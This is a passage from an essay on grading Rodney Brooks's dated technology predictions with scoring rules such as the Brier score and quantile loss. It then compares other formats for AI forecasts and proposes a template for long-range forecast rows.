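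Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, offer a method that can use every row at any time. It comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that medical researchers use when a study ends before every patient has recovered or died. The grader picks a cut-off date and counts anything later, in both the forecast and the outcome, as falling on that date.

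If the event in a NET 2028 prediction hasn't happened by a cut-off at the start of 2026, the predicted date and the event date both move to 2026, so the loss is zero. If it still hasn't happened by a cut-off at the start of 2030, the event date moves to 2030 and the predicted date stays at 2028, so the loss is 0.1 × 2, or 0.2. If the event had instead happened at the start of 2024, the loss would be 0.9 × 2, or 1.8, with the 2026 cut-off and 0.9 × 4, or 3.6, with a cut-off at the start of 2028.

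The cut-off score is still proper, but it depends only on what a forecast implies about the period before the cut-off. Two forecasters who agree about everything up to 2026 get the same score, even if one expects the invention in 2030 and the other in 2200. The score also treats a cancelled project as a very late one. According to Brooks, the customer who had paid a deposit for the trip around the Moon cancelled in 2024. The loss for NET 2020 would still grow by 0.1 a year and reach 3.0 when the list ends in 2050.

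The adjustment must not depend on the forecast under review. In Jonkers and colleagues' experiments, some existing methods that filled in missing information from the forecast itself could rank a worse forecast above the true one. Brooks's early calls carry a similar risk, because he fills in the missing outcome with his own opinion. Counting the six NET dates that he marked correct early, in July 2026, raises his hit rate on NET dates from 94% to 96%.

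### The missing confidence level

All three scores depend on a number that isn't on Brooks's list. The Brier score needs a probability, the quantile loss needs the level of the quantile, and the interval score needs the chance of a miss. Brooks's remark that he was "100% sure" of his NET dates doesn't help much. If an event has no chance of happening before its NET date, the quantile level is zero, so there is no penalty however late the event happens, and the safest date is again the earliest one. For a window with no chance of a miss, the interval score would divide by zero.

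A grader therefore has to assume a level, and the assumption can decide the result. A NET date is a cautious limit at 10% and a best guess at 50%. The next table shows the quantile loss for five of Brooks's NET dates and for an imaginary rival whose dates are all five years later, with a cut-off at the start of 2026.

| Prediction | Outcome by 2026 | Brooks at 10% | Rival at 10% | Brooks at 50% | Rival at 50% |
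|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People reach orbit on a US rocket, NET 2019 | May 2020 | 0.14 | 3.24 | 0.70 | 1.80 |
| "Next big thing" in AI, NET 2023 | Mid-2023 | 0.05 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Paid trip around the Moon, NET 2020 | Not yet | 0.60 | 0.10 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| Driverless freeway lane, NET 2021 | Not yet | 0.50 | 0 | 2.50 | 0 |
| Weekly suborbital flights, NET 2022 | Not yet | 0.40 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
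| Total | | 1.69 | 5.59 | 8.45 | 3.55 |

Brooks wins easily if his dates were cautious limits and loses badly if they were best guesses. The two forecasters tie at a level of about 28%. Five rows are too few to judge him, and the date for the "next big thing" comes from his own generous grade. The table still shows why he can have an almost perfect record and call himself too optimistic: his dates did well as limits, though several were far too early as guesses.

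The Brier score also depends on the probability we assume Brooks gave each date. If he gave each of the 17 NET dates that have arrived a 5% chance of being beaten, his average score is 0.055, because one was. That is slightly better than the 0.059 for "nothing changes". If he meant 20%, his average is 0.075, which is worse than the baseline. Taken literally, "100% sure" means a 0% chance, which gives him the same score as the baseline. The small advantage at 5% also depends entirely on counting the venture capitalist date as beaten. If that date held, "nothing changes" has a perfect score and no forecast can do better.

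The record is not enough to determine what chance of failure Brooks had in mind for each date. If the 17 dates were independent, the chance of at most one failure would be 79% with a 5% chance of failure per date, 48% with 10%, and 12% with 20%. The dates are linked, which makes the evidence even weaker.

Windows have the same problem. Suppose that weekly suborbital flights begin at the start of 2029, two years after Brooks's window closes. His penalty is 25 if the window is treated as an 80% interval but 13 if it is treated as a 50% interval, because each year outside the window adds 10 points at 80% and 4 at 50%. A rival with a 15-year window starting in 2022 would get a penalty of 15 in both cases, which is better than Brooks's at 80% but worse at 50%.

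### How much accuracy coarse categories lose

Friedman and colleagues tested the objection that forecasters can't honestly be more precise than "unlikely", "possible" or "likely". They sorted their tournament forecasts, which people had made as percentages, into categories, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category, and recalculated the Brier scores. With three equal categories, for example, every forecast below 33% became 16.7%. If the original percentages had been false precision, this rounding should not have made the scores worse.

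The table gives the increase in the Brier score after rounding. "Superforecasters" were the top 2% of participants each year.

| Categories | All forecasters, mean | All forecasters, median | Superforecasters, mean | Superforecasters, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven, as US intelligence agencies define them | 0.7% | 0.9% | 6.1% | 1.7% |
| Seven of equal size | 1.9% | 1.2% | 40.4% | 10.2% |
| Three of equal size | 11.8% | 7.3% | 236.1% | 54.7% |
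| Two of equal size | 31.4% | 22.1% | 562.0% | 141.7% |

With three categories, the average forecaster lost about 12% and the superforecasters' average error more than tripled. The best forecasters lost most because they often, and rightly, gave probabilities close to 0% or 100%. A forecast of 2% for something that doesn't happen scores 0.0004. Rounded to 16.7%, it scores 0.028, about 70 times as much. The median is a better guide to a typical question, and the superforecasters' median error still rose by more than half.

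A window is a three-way scheme of this kind, with "unlikely" before the NET date, "likely" after the BY date and nothing definite in between. A NET date alone gives only the "unlikely" period. Brooks may well have had finer distinctions in mind, but all his NET rows have the same label.

We can't tell from the study how much a 30-year list loses. People made these forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, and no forecast was for several years ahead. Within that range, the benefit of precision didn't depend on short horizons, but a forecaster thinking about 2048 may have much less precision to lose.

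The loss also depends on where the categories begin and end. The intelligence agencies' scheme also has seven categories, but its outermost ones are only about five percentage points wide. The superforecasters' average loss was 6% with this scheme, compared with 40% with seven equal categories. If everyone understood NET to mean a chance of less than 5%, rounding would cause a much smaller loss than in the three-way test, where "unlikely" covered everything up to 33%.

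Rounding can help overconfident forecasters. Someone who is sometimes wrong when "100% sure" might score better if a grader replaced the 100% with 95%. For forecasts below 14% or above 86%, rounding to seven equal categories slightly improved the median score across all forecasters but made the average worse.

Friedman and colleagues found that education and numeracy hardly predicted the ability to use fine distinctions once they took forecasting skill into account. Practice did predict it, and so did an hour of training in probability. The average superforecaster could make use of about 11 categories, compared with the three that a window provides.

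## Brackets compared with other formats, and a template for AI forecasts

Brooks could have expressed his views in other formats. People who forecast AI today also use percentage probabilities for fixed dates, lists sorted by confidence, bets with written terms, and general statements about where a field is heading.

### Percentages for fixed dates

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting surveys and tournaments, asks a standing panel questions about AI. The project's working paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys of superforecasters and experts such as computer scientists and economists, with the general public for comparison.

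In April and May 2026 the panel estimated when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labor. AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of the panelists agree that such a system exists.

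The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. The experts then named dates on the assumption that it does happen, so their median of 2050 sounds earlier than the full forecast:

| AGI by | Chance if it arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

Multiplying the median answers to two questions gives a rough overall 50% date in the late 2050s. If this median expert had said "AGI no earlier than 2040", then by the expert's own estimates the prediction would have had about a 20% chance of being wrong. Readers could not have inferred that from the date alone, nor that the expert saw a 20% chance of no AGI this century.

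The panel also forecasts quantities. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures software tasks by how long they take a human expert and looks for the longest ones a model completes 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. A forecast of "three hours, no earlier than 2027" would have been proved wrong that day. The expert forecast was still unresolved, though progress was clearly faster than it implied.

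The panel sometimes answers the same question twice, which also shows how its forecasts change. Over nine months, superforecasters raised their average estimate of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.50 to 7.89, on a scale where credit cards rate 7 and the rise of humans rates 10. The experts raised theirs less, from 7.86 to 8.06.

In June and July 2026 the panel made conditional forecasts, which a plain date can't express. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progresses slowly, and 500,000 if it progresses rapidly. At most one of these forecasts can be checked against what happens, because at most one of the conditions will be met.

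Using percentages doesn't prevent confusion about wording. The institute once had to correct its account of a survey result because it had presented the answers as probabilities when the question had not asked for probabilities. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the mistake.

### Lists with confidence labels

Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent skeptic of generative AI, publishes predictions every year. In *Review of past predictions*, he made 25 predictions for 2025, 17 with high confidence, six with medium and two with low. All of them ran to the end of the year, so readers had to wait only twelve months to check them.

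In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. Brooks has the same score for the "no earlier than" (NET) dates that have arrived. Both scores overstate the forecaster's skill because they come mostly from predicting that little would change. In nine of the 17, Marcus predicted that something would "continue", such as copyright lawsuits, modest profits or hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). In most of the others, he predicted that something wouldn't happen. A forecast that 2025 would be like 2024 would have done about as well.

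Some of the predictions were also worded very safely. A few embarrassing mistakes by chatbots would be enough to show that unreliability continued to "haunt" generative AI. Other predictions were much easier to get wrong, such as the one that AI would replace less than 10% of the work force.

Labels like these are useful if the high-confidence predictions come true more often than the rest. Marcus didn't say how many of the eight medium- and low-confidence predictions came true, so readers can't compare them. One of the low-confidence predictions was that a large cyberattack involving generative AI "may well" happen, and it is hard to see how that could have been wrong.

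His 2026 list has no labels. The first prediction is that AGI won't arrive "in 2026 (or 7)", which means no earlier than 2028. In the last, he predicts that he will do worse than last year, because the field has become more open to new ideas. If he had given a percentage for each item, he could have said how much worse he expected to do.

### Bets with written terms

In 2002 Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. Kurzweil's side is BY 2029 and Kapor's is NET 2030, so exactly one of them will be right.

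Alan Turing's 1950 paper left most details of the test open. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) filled them in. Three judges each hold two-hour text conversations with one computer and three humans, for a total of 24 hours. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four from least to most human, and the computer's median rank has to match or beat that of at least two of the humans. The computer and the three humans may all lie about who they are.

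Kurzweil and Kapor each appoint one member of a committee, and those two members choose the third. If either man is no longer available, the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, appoints someone to represent his views. The bettors can change the rules only by agreement and only for stated reasons, such as a rule that turns out to be unfair or impossible to carry out. Brooks, by contrast, could loosen his definition of a driverless taxi without anyone else's agreement.

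The rules also provide for a final test in 2029. Several of Brooks's dates held because nobody tried to do what he had described, which is much less likely to happen with this bet.

The bet is still open. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) put Kurzweil's chance of winning at 85% in September 2025. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) describes disagreement over whether language models have already passed the Turing test. This disagreement doesn't affect the bet, which depends on the votes of three judges.

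A bet reveals little about how confident each side is. In another bet, Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, disagree about whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, as judged by a panel. Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if it can, and Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if it can't. On the stakes alone, Brundage should accept only if he thinks the chance that AI will succeed is above 20,000 ÷ 22,000, or about 91%, and Marcus should accept if he thinks it is anything below that. Marcus's own estimate could be 5% or 85%, and the two men added a note that the odds don't mean he lacks confidence.

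### Directional statements

On 26 March 2025 Brooks posted five new predictions on social media, and three weeks later he put them on his blog. *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* gives them all the same deadline, 1 January 2036, but no dates for particular events. Brooks calls the predictions "directional", and later explained that they concern whether certain things will happen in the decade, not when.

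| Subject | What Brooks expects | What could prove him wrong | Words that are hard to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum computers | The successful ones will imitate physical systems instead of running general programs | A general-purpose quantum computer succeeds | "Successful" |
| Self-driving cars | Only Waymo and Zoox will decide whether they succeed in the US | Another company builds the leading US service | "No one else matters" |
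| Humanoid robots | Their dexterity will stay far below that of human hands, and walking ones will be unsafe near people unless the mechanics change | A robot hand comes close to a human one | "Pathetic", "too unsafe" |
| Neural computation | Several rivals to today's artificial neurons will appear, with no clear winner | One of them takes over, or none appears | "Clear winners", "impactful" |
| Language models | The best uses will need models that can trace an answer to its data, and mechanisms that restrict them | Models without either work well in most uses | "Key" |

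Some of these predictions contain a NET date. For example, if no clear winner emerges in neural computation by 2036, any winner will come no earlier than 2036. The dexterity prediction also has a NET date. However, Brooks wrote "beyond 2036", while his decade ends on the first day of that year, so it is unclear whether a good robot hand that appeared in the summer of 2036 would count against him.

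A bigger difficulty is that Brooks hasn't said how dexterous a robot would have to be to no longer count as "pathetic". In January 2026 he commented that today's deployed robots are a long way below dexterity that would still be pathetic, and that hands "may improve markedly" by 2036. Robots could therefore get much better at handling objects without refuting him. He was answering a claim by the head of a humanoid robot company that such robots will be in 10% of US households by 2030. That forecast looks wildly optimistic, but anyone with a household survey can check it. In 2018 Brooks would probably have replied with a date of his own.

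Brooks's language-model prediction is also so broad that it is easy to find examples that fit it, and he did not say what he would expect to see if he were wrong. As signs that it was coming true, he mentioned that Google's Gemini now gives links to its sources and that he had seen an advertisement on a San Francisco bus for a company that keeps AI systems under control.

### Dropping the tables

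In July 2026 Brooks announced that his yearly reviews would no longer include the long tables, because the dates were getting sparser and many technologies had gone in directions nobody expected in 2018. He will go on reviewing the same fields every January, follow the five directional predictions until 2037, and mention each dated prediction when its date comes up.

The dates are still online in both the 2018 post and the July one. But the July tables leave out the comments Brooks wrote beside his predictions in 2018. One of these said that flying cars might not go on sale before 2050, and a reader who starts with the newest list won't see that doubt. Future reviews won't show all the open predictions side by side either, so it will be harder to notice if he forgets one.

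Mentioning a prediction only when its date comes up also doesn't suit a NET date, because the prediction can fail earlier. If somebody builds a robot like a dog in 2039, Brooks's NET 2048 fails that year, and readers shouldn't have to wait until 2048 to be told. He will presumably mention anything so striking in his yearly summary of robotics, but a less famous failure could go unmentioned.

Brooks's reason about sparse dates doesn't require dropping the tables, because by his count only 19 predictions were still open, and those would fit in a short table. His other reason is more serious. A dated prediction is about an event that somebody had already imagined, like a freeway lane for driverless cars, and it is mainly of historical interest once people stop pursuing that idea. A directional statement can stay relevant when the field changes direction. In 2030, Brooks's claim about human intervention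 in driverless taxis will probably be more informative than his old prediction about the lane.

### The case for brackets

A NET date is easy to understand, which matters if the purpose is public accountability. Readers of Brooks's blog could dispute individual rows without learning what a quantile is.

Brackets also take little work to maintain. One blogger has kept his up for eight years. The expert panel needs monthly surveys and a staff, and its AGI question depends on there being a panel to vote on it, possibly as late as 2099. Kurzweil and Kapor needed a foundation to look after their bet for 27 years.

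Exact percentages can also give a forecast false precision. A roboticist may be sure that a household robot is more than ten years away and have no basis for choosing between 2% and 6%. Ignorance of this kind led Brooks to leave out a prediction at the end of 2017. With Bitcoin trading above $12,000, he nearly predicted when it would fall to $200, but he had no expertise in such prices and the market made no sense to him. The tournament in which finer percentages improved the scores covered questions that closed within months, so it can't show that they help a forecaster looking 30 years ahead.

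The most persuasive argument for dates over probabilities is that a single outcome can clearly show that a date was wrong, but not that a probability was. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reported a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. As Williams reported in November 2026, Levent Alpöge proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude, 14 years before the deadline. The experts had thought such a result more likely than not, and this one case can't show that they should have said 90%. But a mathematician who had said "no earlier than 2030" would clearly have been wrong.

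### The case for probabilities

A NET date is plainly wrong if the event happens before it, but a date that is much too early isn't counted as an error. When forecasts are given as percentages, a forecaster who is too cautious also gets a worse score.

A phrase such as "no earlier than 2031" can also hide small differences in probability that matter a great deal to a government deciding whether to prepare. In a tournament about threats to humanity that began in 2022, participants estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters said 1% and experts said 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups could have agreed on "no earlier than 2031", even though the experts' estimate was nine times as high.

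Many probability forecasts give much stronger evidence of a forecaster's accuracy than one does. If events that the superforecasters gave a 1% chance happen one time in ten, their probabilities are too low. The same tournament found that AI had improved on benchmarks faster than the participants expected. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* could check a whole survey after one year because the participants had given numbers.

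Percentages are also easier to revise. In 2022, when DeepMind released Gato, a single system that could both chat and play video games, one Metaculus user moved his date for "weakly general" AI from 2034 to 2026. He explained in a comment on the forum LessWrong that he had doubted anyone would bother to combine those abilities. Brooks changed his mind about electric cars almost every year but left his date at 2027, so readers had to find the changes in his commentary. He could have listed new dates beside the old ones, but that would have made his tables even longer.

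A scored record also makes empty boasting harder. In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Jotto999 (2022) accused Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, of acting as if he had forecast better than Metaculus users when he had no record there to compare. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo objected that Yudkowsky had never said he had a great track record, and Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied". Kokotajlo also thought his own AGI forecasts were better than the typical ones on Metaculus, but he wouldn't call this a track record because most of the questions about AGI hadn't resolved.

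Another commenter, Zack M. Davis, warned that deciding afterward whose view was "less surprised" is about as subjective as the views themselves, so it doesn't establish a track record. His example came from the long debate about AI between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson had once expected AI to learn from Cyc, a handwritten database of common-sense facts, well before it could learn from ordinary human writing. Language models seem to have refuted him, which looks like a point for Yudkowsky.

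This complaint supports written forecasts in general more than it supports percentages. Brooks's brackets have produced a record, though a flawed one, that others can inspect, while the experts' percentages for AGI in 2050 haven't yet. The complaint applies most strongly to directional statements, because somebody has to judge afterward how well events match the wording.

### A template

A format for AI forecasts could keep the dates and add what they lack. *Hurtling through 2026*, a post from August 2026, comes close. Its author had chosen five areas, including video games and mathematics, and named two tasks in each, one that AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. If those percentages are right, AI should manage about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones. The post reports where all ten stood in August.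 Each pair of tasks brackets how difficult a task AI will manage by a set date, rather than when it will manage a set task.

For forecasts over many years, each row would contain:

1. The event, in words that a stranger could apply, and a judge who has made no forecast about it.
2. Two dates, each with the probability that the event will have happened by then.
3. A horizon, after which nobody will grade the row, and the probability that the event will not have happened by the horizon.
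4. The premise, meaning what the forecaster assumes other people will be trying to do, and what happens to the grade if they stop.
5. A status: open, leaning one way, or settled. Only settled rows count toward the score.
6. The score and the baseline, both chosen before publication.
7. A dated copy on a site that the forecaster can't edit.

The probability that the event happens by the later date must be at least the probability for the earlier date, and at most 100% minus the probability of "not by the horizon". A skeptic with no idea when the event will happen doesn't have to invent a BY date, and can instead give small probabilities for two early dates.

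The rule about premises is for cases like the freeway lane, where nobody tried. Cancelling the prediction would be unfair to a forecaster who expected a lack of interest, and full credit would be too generous to one who didn't. A simple rule is to keep the grade, mark the row "nobody tried", and report the hit rate with and without such rows. A forecaster who means "if companies keep trying" can write that condition into the event, as the expert panel did with slow and rapid progress, but the row may then never get a grade.

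For statuses, a website called the AI Forecast Ledger already does something similar. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed 11 well-known forecasts in September, of which five were settled and one had come true. It marked three of the others "on track" and three "pending", and counted none of the six. Brooks could have marked his seven early grades from July 2026 in this way. (The ledger's hit rate of 20% says little about AI forecasters, since the site picks the "loudest" predictions.)

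The forecaster has to choose the baseline beforehand because the choice can determine whose forecasts look good. "Companies will do what they say" was a terrible forecast for driverless cars in 2018 but nearly right for recent AI software. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had expected far too little, experts somewhat too little, and company leaders slightly too much. He estimates that what the leaders promised in six months took between six and 18 months. A skeptic who beat this baseline on driverless cars could lose to it on AI software, and would then be tempted to switch to another.

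### Three rows rewritten

All the probabilities in this table are invented illustrations. They are not estimates by Brooks or anyone else.

| Event | By the earlier date | By the later date | Not by the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot like a dog | 2% by the end of 2037 | 8% by the end of 2047 | 90% by the end of 2049 |
| Dexterous robot hand | 3% by the end of 2030 | 15% by the end of 2035 | 60% by the end of 2040 |
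| AI that improves its own algorithms | 60% by the end of 2026 | 75% by the end of 2028 | 20% by the end of 2030 |

Brooks's original wording for the dog was "A robot that seems as intelligent, as attentive, and as faithful, as a dog", with NET 2048. The table expresses the same limit as the end of 2047. "Seems" makes this a question about people's impressions, so dog owners should decide it. For example, 50 households that have owned a dog could live with the robot for six months, with no remote operator. The event would count as having happened if at least half of them rated the robot as highly as their dog on all three qualities. An animal-behavior researcher who has made no forecast would run the trial and publish the answers.

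The premise is that somebody will be trying to build companion robots. If nobody is, the row gets the "nobody tried" mark. The baseline could be the average answer of ten other roboticists who fill in the same row on the same day. "Nothing changes" would be a poor baseline, because if no such robot appears, it will score better than any skeptic who gave the event even a small chance.

The dexterity claim needs more work, since "Deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands" doesn't name an event. Brooks complains that the robots in today's videos mostly pinch things, slowly, and that he has seen none feel for an object it can't see or handle several small objects in one hand. A row based on these complaints could require a robot hand on general sale to do ten listed tasks of this kind, without a remote operator, at half the speed of an average adult and with 95% success.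 An independent testing laboratory would judge the results. The ten tasks have to be listed from the start, or the makers and the skeptics will each propose their own in 2035.

Half of human speed is also an invented number. Brooks might call a hand at that speed pathetic, or he might think the threshold far too demanding. He would have to say which, a question his directional version lets him avoid. He would also have to compare the row with his 2018 prediction that dexterous hands would be generally available NET 2030 and BY 2040. If hands are still pathetic at the start of 2036, only the last five years of that window remain. A forecaster who gives a 60% chance of no such hand by the end of 2040 no longer believes the BY date.

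For this row, the makers' own schedules are a natural baseline. Suppose a believer in them gives 50%, 90% and 95% for the three dates. If the hand goes on sale in 2034, the skeptic in the table has an average Brier score of 0.36 and the believer 0.09, where lower is better. If no hand is on sale by the end of 2040, the skeptic scores 0.06 and the believer 0.65. Either forecaster can therefore score badly, whereas a lone NET 2036 would not count against the skeptic if the hand went on sale in 2060. The premise seems likely to hold for now, because companies are spending heavily on humanoid robots, though a forecaster quoted on Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers* considers the machines still experimental and their dexterity immature.

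The forecast of rapid AI progress comes from *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of dated claims. The AI researcher David Dalrymple, known online as Davidad, guessed that "by December 2026 the RSI loop on algorithms will probably be closed". RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make better AI systems, which in turn make better ones. The date has arrived, but the forecast doesn't specify what would count as a closed loop. Some people would call the loop closed if AI proposed most of the new algorithms, even if people still chose which to test.

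A row written in 2025 could have required an AI system to propose, run and evaluate experiments on training algorithms for 90 days, with no person choosing or reviewing individual experiments. The best new algorithm would also have had to match the benchmark score of the company's previous best using half the computing power. The 60% in the table stands for "I would guess" and "probably", though those words could as easily mean 55% or 80%. A deadline of the end of December removes the doubt about whether "by December" includes the month.

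Whoever judges this forecast would need access to the records of a few companies, because everything relevant happens inside them and they have reasons to exaggerate their progress to investors or hide it from rivals. The row should include a condition, set beforehand, that makes it void if no company allows access. Counting the event as "did not happen" in that case would reward skeptics for the companies' secrecy. The premise should also cover a ban, since legislators might restrict such experiments. The expert panel could answer the same question as a baseline. Its earlier forecasts about AI's effect on AI research are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

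### What the template cannot fix

A forecaster can fill in every part of a row and still have no idea what will happen. If Brooks had gone ahead with his Bitcoin prediction, he could have given two dates, two percentages and a reputable exchange as the price source, and the row would have looked as solid as one about robots. Only a long series of scores would reveal the difference, and a forecaster with three rows that run to the 2030s and 2040s won't have one.

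An outcome can also meet precise criteria without settling the question that people cared about. A robot might win over 25 of 50 households with a charming face and a good memory for names, even though a dog trainer would say it is nothing like a dog. Robot hands could come to do the testing laboratory's ten tasks well and little else. A forecaster can reduce this risk by publishing the reason for each test, but the judge then has to decide how much weight to give the reason.

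The template also doesn't help anyone choose what to predict. Brooks's 2018 list covers hyperloops, flying cars and a Mars colony, but not how often SpaceX would launch the Falcon 9, a rocket it was already flying. The Falcon 9 had launched 46 times when he wrote the list and 582 times eight years later, an increase Brooks says he certainly didn't foresee. Because he had made no prediction about it, his biggest surprise in spaceflight didn't count against his record.
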